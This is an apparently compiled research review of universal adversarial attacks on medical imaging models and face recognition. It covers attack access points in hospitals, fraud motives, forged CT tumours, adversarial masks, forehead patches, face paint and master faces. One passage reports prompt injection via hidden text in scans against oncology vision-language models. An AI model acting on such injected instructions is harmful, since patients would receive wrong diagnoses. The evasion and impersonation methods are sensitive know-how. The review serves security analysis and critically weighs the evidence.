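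An average rating of 0.79 does not mean that 79% of the diagnoses changed. GPT-4 was instructed to give 0.2 to 0.3 when the diagnosis stays the same, so an attack that did nothing would still score above zero. MedFocusLeak's average of 0.39 on MedVLM-R1, a medical model trained to reason, is not far above that level. On GPT-5, the average was 0.46 to 0.51 for five kinds of image, within the range described in the instructions as partial or ambiguous. The ratings also compare two answers from the same model, so they don't measure whether either answer is correct.

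Three medical interns also judged some of the images. They rated the harm in MedFocusLeak's false text at 3.94 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for FOA-Attack and 3.1 for M-Attack. They rated its image quality at 3.5, on a scale where 3 means noticeable changes and 5 means no visible difference. That was better than the other two attacks, but it hardly justifies calling the perturbation imperceptible.

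Lowering the pixel limit made the attack less visible but much weaker. On QwenVL, the average rating fell from 0.74 at a limit of 16 to 0.43 at a limit of 4. Ghosh and colleagues expect the method to work less well on pathology slides, which have little background to alter. UTAP avoids this problem because it covers the whole tile.

### Other tests on vision-language models

Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025), in *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, attacked images of confirmed cancers using standard methods, which normally tailor the attack to each image. When the researchers had full access to MedGemma, a medical model, their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Attacks computed on surrogate models succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-5, 37% on MedGemma, 17% on Claude 4.1 Opus and 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The test had only 18 cases, so 6% is about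 one image, and the ranking could easily change with a larger sample.

Users can ask these models many questions about one scan, so an attack can also be universal across questions. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) present an attack meant to work whatever the question. It succeeded 67% of the time on average across three medical models, compared with 62% for an earlier method. Success across questions doesn't imply success across patients' scans. For general-purpose models, Fang (2025), in *One Perturbation Is Enough*, found perturbations that work across inputs and disrupt the match between images and text. The SlideChat experiment is the closest medical equivalent.

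Training on attacked images may help. A medical model trained this way in *SafeMed-R1* (2025) had 91.5% accuracy on clean images and 84.5% under PGD, the repeated gradient attack. If the PGD attack was close to the worst possible, a universal pattern within the same size limit should do no more damage, because an image-specific attack can use any perturbation that a universal one can.

An attacker can also hide written instructions in a scan. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* found all four tested models susceptible across 594 attacks. These attacks exploit a model's ability to read and follow text, so they need no gradients or surrogate model. Resistance to them does not imply resistance to transferred perturbations, or the reverse. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's tests, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable of the four models to hidden instructions, at 69%,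 but the second least vulnerable to transferred perturbations.

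## Could such an attack harm patients in practice?

A universal perturbation can harm a patient only if someone adds it to the image before the model reads it and the model's wrong answer affects the patient's care. Intruders have had several places in hospital networks to do this, but an intruder who gets that far can do worse than add faint noise. Insiders who submit images to someone else's algorithm have a better reason to use such noise, though they don't always need a universal pattern.

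### From the scanner to the clinician

A CT scanner sends its images to a workstation, which sends them over the hospital network to a central archive. Radiologists then open them on their own computers. A diagnostic model may run next to the archive, on the radiologist's computer or at an outside company, and the attacker has to add the pattern before the images reach the model.

The table lists the main places where such an attack could occur. The middle rows follow the description of hospital networks in *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019). The first and last rows follow scenarios in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018).

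| Place | Access the attacker needs | Images within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | Physical access to the camera | Everything that camera takes |
| Scanner workstation | Malware or a login on that computer | New scans from that scanner |
| Network cable | A hidden device and unencrypted traffic | Scans that pass through the cable |
| Archive | A stolen password or a software flaw | Every stored scan |
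| Radiologist's computer | Malware on that computer | Scans opened there |
| Submission to an insurer or regulator | The ordinary right to submit images | The sender's own images |

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether they could intercept CT scans on its network. They entered the radiology department at night, after cleaners had opened the doors, and needed 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the archive. They could control it from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the images crossed the network unencrypted. The archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, said its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". The test covered one hospital several years ago, so it is weak evidence of how well a given hospital protects its scans today.

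Access to the scans does not guarantee that the attack will work. Hirano and colleagues shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels for their classifiers, while an original chest X-ray can measure 2,000 by 3,000. A pattern added in the archive would have to still work after the image is shrunk, so the attacker would need to know how the model's software resizes images.

The attacker would also have to choose which patients to target. Universal perturbations often push most images toward one diagnosis, and staff would soon notice if the model labeled nearly every scan as pneumonia. Malware that alters only certain patients' scans would be harder to detect.

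### Why a fixed pattern is convenient

Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 optimisation steps to attack a single image, and each step needs the model's gradients for that image. Adding a finished universal pattern to a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels takes about 268,000 additions, which any hospital computer can do almost instantly.

Speed matters less here than it does for live video. The radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' study took about ten minutes per scan, so a delay of a few seconds would hardly matter. A universal pattern is more useful because it lets malware work without a copy of the model or a powerful processor. But if the hospital replaces the model, the pattern may stop working, and the malware can't compute a new one.

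A patch on the lens has to be universal. Finlayson and colleagues tested universal patches, but only in image files. On photographs of the retina, the patches reduced a classifier's accuracy from 91.0% to 0.3%, or to 3.9% when the researchers computed them on a separately trained network of the same design. A patch taken from a real image left accuracy at 78.5%. The classifier had only two possible answers, so accuracy near zero probably required two patches, one for each false answer. A single patch stuck to a lens would normally cause only one kind of error.

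### The motive for fraud

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) argues that people inside the health system have financial reasons to attack medical algorithms. It puts US medical fraud at $250 billion and describes "upcoding", in which a clinic bills for a more expensive service than it provided, as rampant. Insurers were using automated fraud detectors and had begun to ask for images and text as proof that a claim was valid.

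Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if its own classifier labels the mole malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could add noise to photographs of harmless moles and bill for unnecessary surgery. Rotating an image to a particular angle can also fool a classifier, and this would be harder to call fraud because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle.

Drug companies could have a similar motive if regulators let algorithms measure the results of clinical trials. A company could perturb the scans taken after treatment so that tumours appear to have shrunk. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that the median cancer drug earned $1.67 billion within four years of approval. Insurers might also cheat if rules required them to pay for eye surgery whenever a model found diabetic eye disease. They could perturb mildly positive images to avoid some of the cost, and patients would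 then lose treatment they needed.

Billing fraud is common, which is evidence of a motive. The evidence for the method is much weaker, because these scenarios assume that an image classifier decides whether someone gets paid, and in 2019 that was mostly a forecast.

### Why not just swap the image?

Someone who can perturb an image can often replace it with another patient's or falsify the written record instead. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) reply that insurers can check for swapped images. They point out that X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could compare each one with the patient's earlier images and with everything the clinic has already submitted. A perturbed image would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient. It might also pass a human audit, particularly in borderline cases, where specialists disagree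 about the diagnosis.

This is a good reply if the insurer makes those checks and relies on the model's answer. It does not help much with an intruder in a hospital, who may be able to change the radiologist's report or the scan itself.

Even in the insurance case, the clinic has to fool a model it does not have. The 2018 paper made this easier by using a surrogate with the same architecture as the target. Image-specific noise then cut the target's accuracy to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin images. The universal perturbations that Hirano and colleagues computed on one architecture were much less effective against others, especially on X-rays and retinal scans.

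A clinic that submits a few images a day also has time to compute new noise for each one. A universal pattern would save it work but leave a trace. If the clinic adds the same pattern v to n images, their average is

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ + v) = x̄ + v

Here x̄ is the average of the clean images. Most differences between patients cancel out when the images are averaged, but v remains. If a pixel typically varies by 50 between images, its average over 1,000 unrelated images varies by only about 50/√1,000, or 1.6. A constant change of 10 could therefore stand out when the insurer compares the clinic with others that use similar cameras. This makes a universal pattern better suited to someone who sells a simple tool to many clinics than to one careful fraudster.

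### Forged tumours

Mirsky and colleagues also showed that an intruder could add or remove signs of cancer in CT scans. Their software changes the visible medical evidence instead of adding noise aimed at a model. It makes a separate change for each scan, so the attack is image-specific. The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre and uses a neural network to fill the gap. One network, trained on large lung nodules, adds a nodule that looks cancerous. Another, trained on tiny harmless nodules, removes signs of cancer. The software then adds matching noise and pastes the cube back. The process is automatic, takes milliseconds and needs no access to the hospital's diagnostic model.

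Three radiologists each read 80 scans without knowing that software had forged 60 of them. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. A lung cancer model that had won a $1 million competition found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with nodules removed. The table published by Mirsky and colleagues shows that the model still found four of the removed cancers, although they write that it was fooled completely.

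Even after being warned about the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. That trial included only five scans of each kind. The paper also gives higher figures of 70% and 90%, but these seem to include the model, which a warning could not have helped.

The researchers also tried a cruder forgery, pasting nodules from other patients into ten scans, and a radiologist recognised all ten as fake. But a good forgery could lead directly to harm. In the first trial, the radiologists thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Forgery is therefore a stronger attack than a universal perturbation for an intruder who wants to hurt a particular patient, because a perturbation leaves a real tumour visible to the doctor.

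### What radiologists notice

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) argues that an expert may easily catch an attack that uses faint noise, because the model's answer no longer matches the image. But this protects patients only if a radiologist examines the image and trusts their own judgment over the model's. This check also works poorly in borderline cases, where a disagreement doesn't look suspicious. Some systems have no such check, including one for diabetic eye disease that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018 as the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input.

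Zhou and colleagues tested a harder case, in which neural networks added cancerous tissue to mammograms or removed it, with changes specific to each image. Before the attack, the diagnostic model correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. The forged versions reversed its answer on 42 of those 44 and 209 of those 319, or 69.1% overall. The model was not very reliable even without an attack, missing 30 of the 74 cancers.

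Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake, when half were fake. They later studied 100 real images beside their forged versions and repeated the test on new images.

| Years of experience | Fakes spotted, before → after training | Real images recognised, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
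| 7 | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

On average, the training raised the share of fakes spotted only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images recognised fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues still consider the training promising. The specialists worked with images at reduced resolution, which may have hidden useful detail.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital, where fakes would presumably be rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 mammograms are fake. The specialist who did best at spotting fakes before training would catch about 7 of them but also flag about 600 real images.

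The specialists in the study were not asked for a diagnosis, so the study doesn't measure how many cancers they would have missed. It also doesn't show how often doctors would overrule a model misled by a universal perturbation.

### Incidents so far

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose members co-wrote the *Science* article, likewise said that adversarial examples had not had a significant impact in the real world. The later reader study was also an experiment. The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because a hospital that does not check its scans for tampering might never notice a faint perturbation.

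More ordinary cyberattacks have already disrupted care. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Criminals who get into a hospital network can demand money without knowing anything about its diagnostic models.

### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

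The same FDA document, issued on 3 February 2026, is the agency's current guidance on device cybersecurity. It applies to devices that contain software, whether or not they connect to a network. It counts hospital networks and other connected equipment as part of the "medical device system", so a manufacturer has reason to consider what happens if someone alters a scan on its way to the model. Its recommendations include threat modelling (working out how someone might attack the system), security testing, and controls for authentication and data integrity. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can meet the underlying legal requirements in other ways.

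An FDA draft from January 2025 specifically covers AI-enabled devices. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the FDA recommends adversarial training, input verification, anomaly detection and continuous monitoring of a model's performance. Manufacturers should also include AI-specific threats in their threat models. In spring 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA still planned to issue a final version, and an FDA agenda puts it on the lower-priority "B-list". In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, seeking comments on risk assessment, evaluation and monitoring.

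Of the recommended measures, input verification is the most relevant to a perturbation added inside a hospital. The scanner could attach a digital signature to each image, and the model could reject any image that didn't match its signature. This would also expose a forged tumour. The standard file format for medical scans already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen an archive that used them. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a similar check that uses a digital fingerprint stored when the image is captured. Regulators could require it by extending existing rules for clinical laboratories. Neither method would detect a patch on the lens, because the camera would sign or fingerprint the image with the patch already in it.

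The FDA's guidance may not cover the fraud scenario, because it applies to medical devices, and software that an insurer uses only to approve or reject claims may not count as one.

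## Can one worn pattern make anyone unrecognisable to face recognition?

An attacker can try to fool face recognition by wearing a pattern, without the access to the image file that altering a medical scan requires. In the most relevant test so far, a face mask with one printed design hid 29 of 30 people from a face recognition system, but the researchers had computed the design on the same model that the system used. Patterns worn on the forehead or painted on the face have hidden people less reliably, especially from some newer models.

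### From the camera to a name

A camera records video, and a face detector finds the faces in each frame. Software then aligns each face, turning and scaling it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A network f converts the aligned face x into an embedding, and the system compares this with the stored embedding eᵢ of each enrolled person. It picks the most similar one and reports a match only if the similarity reaches a threshold τ:

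cos(f(x), eᵢ) ≥ τ

Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, distinguish verification, which compares a face with one person's record, from identification, which searches a whole list. In both, evasion only requires a similarity below the threshold τ, so the face's embedding can end up anywhere that meets this condition, whereas impersonation has to bring it close to one particular person's embedding.

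This freedom makes a universal evasion pattern plausible. Embeddings often have 512 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically within about 1/√512, or 0.04, of zero. So if a pattern dominated the embedding regardless of the wearer's face, that embedding would be dissimilar to those of almost all enrolled faces.

### Glasses and hats for one wearer

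The first worn patterns were each made for a particular person. For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured eyeglass frames for three members of their team. The frames covered about 6% of the face image and prevented correct recognition in 97 to 100% of photographs, with one exception. In that case, the wearer needed larger frames and succeeded 80% of the time. The attack was white-box, and the two networks were trained to recognise only 10 and 143 people. Each pair of frames worked across many photographs of its wearer, so it was universal across images but not across people. The team later designed frames that did not have to be made for one wearer.

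In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put a paper sticker on a hat, again with a separate design for each of ten people. They had full access to the model they attacked, a widely used one called ArcFace. The stickers usually cut the similarity to the wearer's enrolled face by more than 0.5, but had less effect on other models. The stickers worked best low on the forehead, and many looked like raised eyebrows.

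### One mask for many faces

*Adversarial Mask*, by Zolfi and colleagues, used one pattern for everybody instead of a separate design for each person. They computed the pattern from 500 photographs of 100 people, half of them women, by digitally putting the mask on each face and adjusting the mask's colours.

A flat picture of a mask would look wrong on a turned head, so the method first estimates the face's three-dimensional shape from the photograph. It uses that shape to unwrap both the face and the mask onto a common flat map. It then combines them and projects the result back into the photograph. It also randomly shifts and rotates the mask and varies its brightness, contrast and noise. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a change to any pixel of the mask would affect the final embedding.

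The optimisation then solves

minimise E[(1/|J|) Σⱼ (cos(fⱼ(R(M, x)), eⱼ) + 1) / 2] + λ L_tv

Here M is the mask, R puts it on the face in photograph x, and eⱼ is that person's enrolled embedding under model fⱼ. The average is over people, photographs, random changes and a set J of one or more models. L_tv is the same total variation penalty as for printed patches. With λ set to 0.1, the similarity term matters most.

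On photographs of 200 other people, the average similarity to the enrolled face was about 0.7 without a mask and 0.1 with the adversarial mask. Masks tailored to each person lowered it by only about 0.1 more. Universal patterns that hide objects from detectors lose much more effectiveness relative to tailored ones. Alignment probably helps the universal mask, because it puts every face, and therefore every mask, in nearly the same position.

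The pattern looks like the lower half of a face, and looks male even when the researchers used only photographs of women. Masks printed with a real man's or woman's lower face reduced the similarity to about 0.45, compared with roughly 0.55 for plain masks. Resembling someone else's mouth and chin therefore explains some of the effect, but much less than the optimisation does.

The pattern also transferred between related models. A mask computed on a 100-layer ArcFace network reduced the average similarity to 0.17 on the 50-layer version and 0.28 on the 18-layer version. But all nine models in the study are ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the pattern would transfer to a different kind of model.

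### Thirty people in a corridor

For the physical test, Zolfi and colleagues used a network camera to film 15 men and 15 women, who each walked along a long corridor seven times. They set the threshold at 0.38, which gave a false acceptance rate of 1%. The enrolled embeddings included some made from photographs with a standard mask digitally added, which made evasion harder.

| Worn on the face | Frames in which the system recognised the person |
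|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.83% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.76% |
| Standard blue mask | 53.04% |
| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial mask, fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial mask, paper | 4.61% |

The system identified someone only after recognising them in seven out of ten consecutive frames. It identified one of the 30 people who wore the adversarial fabric mask, and at least 25 of the 30 with each of the non-adversarial masks. This included the masks printed with ordinary faces, even though the system recognised their wearers in only about 30% of frames. A single run of ten frames can be enough to identify someone, so a pattern that prevents recognition in most frames can still fail to hide its wearer.

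This was a white-box test, because the system ran the same ArcFace network that the researchers used to compute the mask. They later cropped the faces from the video, ran them through other models and got similar results.

The researchers also tried a simple countermeasure, in which the software covers the worn mask with a digital picture of a plain blue one before computing the embedding. In the corridor videos, this raised recognition from 5.72% of frames to 57.3%, slightly above the rate for people who really wore a blue mask. The substitution therefore removed nearly all of the pattern's effect, leaving only the ordinary difficulty of recognising a half-covered face. It depends on the software finding the mask and covering it completely, and they did not test a pattern designed to interfere with either step.

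A commercial camera may be harder to fool. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested five attack methods on one without access to its model. Five volunteers held a phone showing the adversarial pattern near the mouth. Patterns made with the *Adversarial Mask* method prevented correct recognition in 28% of trials, compared with 56% for the best of the team's own methods. A blank screen or a random pattern had no effect. The test doesn't measure how well the fabric mask would do, because a phone covers less of the face and the researchers computed new patterns for each volunteer. Patterns tailored to one person should work better than universal ones, so the low success rates are stronger evidence that the camera is hard to fool.

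### A forehead patch made from scores

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a patch called GaP using only a model's similarity scores, whereas the mask's designers needed its gradients. The patch is a grey rectangle with a left-right symmetric pattern, worn on the forehead.

The search starts with a blank patch. In each round, it generates random soft-edged blobs, tries adding each one and keeps the one that most reduces this sum:

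Σ sim(x with patch, y), for x and y in {A, B}

A and B are two photographs of the same person. The search occasionally restarts from a blank patch so that one unlucky early choice doesn't spoil the result. The paper reports a total of about 10,000 queries to ArcFace in its summary, but roughly 20,000 in its description of the optimisation. One commercial service allows free users 20 requests a minute, so 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours. At its paid rate of ten a second, they would take about 17 minutes.

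Kaznacheev and colleagues describe the patch as universal across people, but they don't say outright whether the same patch was used in every test. The table shows the share of comparisons on LFW, a standard collection of photographs of public figures, in which the similarity fell below the threshold. The researchers used only ArcFace to compute the patch.

| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
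|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Someone else's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

An unoptimised picture of another person's forehead fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time, so much of GaP's success on FaceNet may come from the model's sensitivity to any change to the forehead rather than from strong transfer. The ArcFace result is better evidence that the search itself works.

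A coloured version of the patch succeeded only 70.1% of the time on ArcFace, and an asymmetric version 65.4%. Excluding colour and requiring symmetry probably helped because they left fewer possible patterns to search. Most of the patch's effect came from the strip just above the eyebrows, and the top of the patch hardly mattered. The hat stickers also worked best low on the forehead.

Ten people then wore printed patches and walked towards a camera for a minute, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72% of frames, and FaceNet in 92 to 99%. ArcFace therefore recognised them correctly in about 28 to 37% of frames. That is close to the rate for the face-print masks in the corridor, which failed to hide at least 25 of 30 people. The two studies score recognition differently, but GaP might well fail against a system that combines evidence from several frames. The researchers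 also concede that people would notice the patch.

### Face paint that anyone can copy

A printed pattern needs a good printer and careful fitting. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, looked for designs that people could paint on by hand. They limited the search to stripes and chevrons, each described by its width, angle and colours, and used gradients to find the values that most reduced similarity to the enrolled face. The same design is meant to work on every face. Because a painter can't copy it exactly, they also tested versions with slightly different colours, widths and angles, and found that these changes mostly made little difference.

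The team first tested the patterns by blending them into photographs. For a more realistic simulation, they asked GPT-5.2 to paint the designs onto 92 photographs of 32 people. Finally, they painted three designs on 20 volunteers, with each application taking five to ten minutes, and took 1,120 photographs, including control shots without paint. The table shows how accurately some of the ten models matched the volunteers' photographs. The best pattern was a chevron design computed on TransFace.

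| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| IResNet-50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet-100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet-18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

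TransFace still recognised the volunteers 90.7% of the time, even though it was the model used to design the pattern. The most resistant model was IResNet-18, a convolutional network and the smallest IResNet. Borsukiewicz and colleagues emphasise how well transformers and the larger IResNets resisted the paint, but neither size nor the use of a transformer fully explains which models the paint can fool.

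The chevrons had worked far better in simulation, reducing average accuracy to 26.2% on the GPT-5.2 images, compared with 80.2% on real faces. One reason for the difference is that the volunteers' photographs were unusually easy to match, with good lighting and all the pictures of each person taken on one day. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not enough to bring them below the threshold for a match. Face ID also failed to unlock several volunteers' phones while they wore an adversarial pattern, possibly because it requires a closer match.

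### Getting past a watchlist

London's Metropolitan Police compare passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). The corridor system's threshold would be unusable there. At a false acceptance rate of 1% per comparison, each innocent passer-by would match about 170 people on the list:

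17,000 × 0.01 = 170

The police reported ten false alerts from more than 3 million faces in a year. If the watchlist was about the same size throughout, that is one false alert in roughly 5 billion comparisons. Part of the difference must come from a better model, but reducing false alerts with the same model requires a higher threshold, which makes evasion easier. Komkov and Petiushko cite thresholds for ArcFace that range from 0.328, where 10% of acceptances are false, to 0.823, where 0.1% are. Many unaltered faces in the mask study would have failed to match at 0.823, since their average similarity was about 0.7.

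A wanted person therefore has some advantages over the participants in the corridor, but the main disadvantage is not knowing the face recognition model. The strongest result, 29 out of 30, comes from a test in which the attacker knew the model. No study described here tests a worn universal pattern against a working police system.

People can also avoid recognition more easily by covering more of the face. In *Masking protest*, Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, points out that live face recognition works only if enough of the face is visible, and that a woolly hat can defeat it. An ordinary medical mask was not enough in the corridor test, but a balaclava hides much more. An adversarial mask is mainly useful where a balaclava would attract attention and a medical mask would not.

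### Protecting privacy

People who object to mass identification have the best reason to want a universal pattern. A fugitive could have a mask made to fit their own face, whereas a campaign group could publish one design for thousands of people to print or paint. Sharif and colleagues also saw deniability as a benefit of adversarial glasses, because the wearer could blame a failed match on chance. That excuse wouldn't work for a group of protesters with the same chevrons on their faces.

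London's police used live face recognition at a protest for the first time in May 2026, with cameras at the approaches to an anti-immigration march. Campaigners object that such systems treat everyone as a suspect. A worn pattern offers limited protection here, because it doesn't stop the system from scanning the wearer's face, and someone who isn't on the watchlist is already unlikely to trigger an alert. The system also deletes a person's data within seconds if they don't match, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026).

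Photographs that other people take and keep are a bigger threat to a protester's anonymity. Sampson notes that the public now has face search tools that only intelligence agencies used to have. A pattern could prevent some matches, but to keep the wearer anonymous it would have to work on every clear photograph and with every search tool. With the painted chevrons, the average model still matched about four photographs in five. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, and say it should not be relied on for complete anonymity.

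They also argue that misuse is not a strong concern, because a criminal could just cover their face. This is persuasive for the paint, which is conspicuous and fairly weak, but less persuasive for a mask that looks ordinary and hides almost every wearer from a known model. The Luxembourg Army funded the camouflage research, and the paper mentions military applications alongside protests.

### Guards, liveness checks and newer models

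Human review does little to stop evasion. Police officers check the system's alerts before they act, which protects people from false matches, but a successful evasion produces no alert. An officer would have to notice the pattern on the street. Zolfi and colleagues expected their mask to blend in because they designed it during the COVID-19 pandemic, when masks were common. Sampson observes that the only person on a street in a balaclava may invite closer investigation, and the same could be true of a painted face. Police in England and Wales can sometimes order people to remove face coverings, and they can designate areas where wearing an item that conceals one's identity is an offence.

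Evading recognition is of little use at a locked door, because the door stays shut for anyone the system doesn't recognise. Staff there can also ask people to uncover their faces. Evasion could help someone applying for a second identity document under another name, a fraud that face recognition helps to prevent, but a clerk taking the photograph would normally insist on a bare face.

Liveness checks, which try to distinguish a real face from a photograph, screen or artificial mask, are mainly a defence against impersonation. A check that looks only for signs of life need not reject a person in a fabric mask, because the person is really there, but one that also requires an uncovered face would. Some physical attacks also get past liveness checks. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes 3D-printed face coverings that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile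 systems and two access control systems. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports fooling both recognition models and liveness detectors with a reflection between the face and the camera. The person wears nothing, and the reflection superimposes someone else's features on their face instead of using one pattern for everybody.

Newer recognition models are a more serious obstacle. These studies report no results for the fabric mask or GaP against a transformer, and the face paint had only a small effect on the three transformers it was tested on. Surveillance systems can also use body shape and the way a person walks, which a pattern on the face doesn't change.

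## Can one face or pattern be accepted as many different people?

One picture can pass as many different people if the attacker knows the face recognition model and the system's matching threshold is loose. In the most striking experiment, one altered photograph matched 99% of the photographs of other people. Against a commercial face-comparison service at stricter thresholds, the best universal attack described below matched at most about 7% of people, even with 30 tries.

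### Why impersonation is harder than evasion

Impersonation is harder than evasion because it has to bring a face's embedding close to one particular person's, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions very few directions lead there. Evasion only has to move the embedding away from the wearer's usual one, and nearly any direction will do that.

Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, trained a network to generate adversarial patches for both purposes. It makes a new patch for each pair of source and target photographs, so its impersonation attack is not universal. If z is the embedding of the patched image, s the source's and t the target's, the evasion attack minimises cos(z, s). The impersonation attack mainly minimises

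1 − cos(z, t)

and adds a penalty that pushes z away from s.

Impersonation succeeded 27% of the time on the face recognition model FaceNet. The patch raised the average similarity to the target from 0.18 to 0.48, but similarity to the source fell only from 0.75 to 0.69, so the patched face still resembled the source more than the target. On a ResNet-50 model the success rate was 54%, probably because that model separates people poorly. Even without a patch, it gave unrelated people an average similarity of 0.68.

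The evasion patches cut mean average precision from 90% to 0.4%, and from 72% to 0.4% on a model not used to make them. Comparing these figures with the impersonation results can't show how much harder impersonation is, because the evasion tests used pictures of whole pedestrians, and mean average precision measures how well a system retrieves other images of the same person.

### What an ordinary stranger achieves

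An impersonation attack is only interesting if it beats a stranger who makes no effort at all. Suppose a door camera compares each visitor with 1,000 enrolled people and has a false acceptance rate of 0.1% per comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one person is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If visitors first have to identify themselves, for instance by showing a badge, the camera makes one comparison and the stranger's chance of being accepted is 0.1%.

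Real comparisons are not independent. A stranger still matches one person in 1,000 on average, but some faces match dozens of people and many match nobody. This unevenness lowers the chance that a random stranger gets in, but it makes a few faces far more dangerous than the average suggests. An attacker would want to have or create one of those faces.

### Master faces

A master face is a synthetic face that matches many people. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) borrowed the idea from research on fingerprints. The attack needs no information about the victims. It is universal across people but usually works on only one model.

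Master faces are possible because models spread embeddings unevenly. Suppose any two strangers have a similarity of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.4, so no two strangers match. The average of many such embeddings points in a direction whose similarity to each of them is about

0.25 / √0.25 = 0.5

A face with the average embedding would match everybody. But the average would not help the attacker if strangers' embeddings pointed in unrelated directions, with similarities around zero.

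Real face embeddings form several dense regions instead of a single cone. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues plotted them in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) and found that their master faces lay in dense regions, often near the edge of a cluster. One of these faces matched people of both sexes and several ethnic groups, from children to pensioners.

To find a master face, researchers use a generator network G that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic portrait. They look for the z that matches the most people in a collection:

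maximise the number of people i for whom cos(f(G(z)), eᵢ) ≥ τ

Here f is the recognition model, eᵢ is person i's embedding and τ is the threshold. A count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The search therefore uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a batch of faces, keeps the most successful and samples new ones near them.

The best-known results come from Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*. They made a master face for each of three models and tested it on 1,711 people from LFW, the collection of public figures, whose faces were not used in the search. At thresholds with a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%, it matched 16.6% of them on FaceNet and 17.6% on SphereFace. That is around 300 people, compared with about two for an ordinary stranger's face.

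The paper's headline figure of more than 20% comes from the third model, Dlib, at its developer's recommended threshold. Nine faces together matched 44 to 64% of the people in LFW, but the search for them had used those same people. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) later reported a 3D master face that matched more than 32% of the people in a collection of 3D scans.

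The team also did well with a much cruder method. They generated random faces and kept the best one, which matched 5 to 10% of the test group. These models had very uneven embeddings, and an attacker hardly needed a clever search to exploit them.

### Do master faces work on newer models?

Nguyen and colleagues had already found that master faces transfer badly. They counted an attack as a success if the face merely matched more people than ordinary impostors did. Master faces made on one model and one collection of people succeeded in 7 of 24 attacks on the same model with new collections. When the model's architecture, its training data and the collection were all different, only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded.

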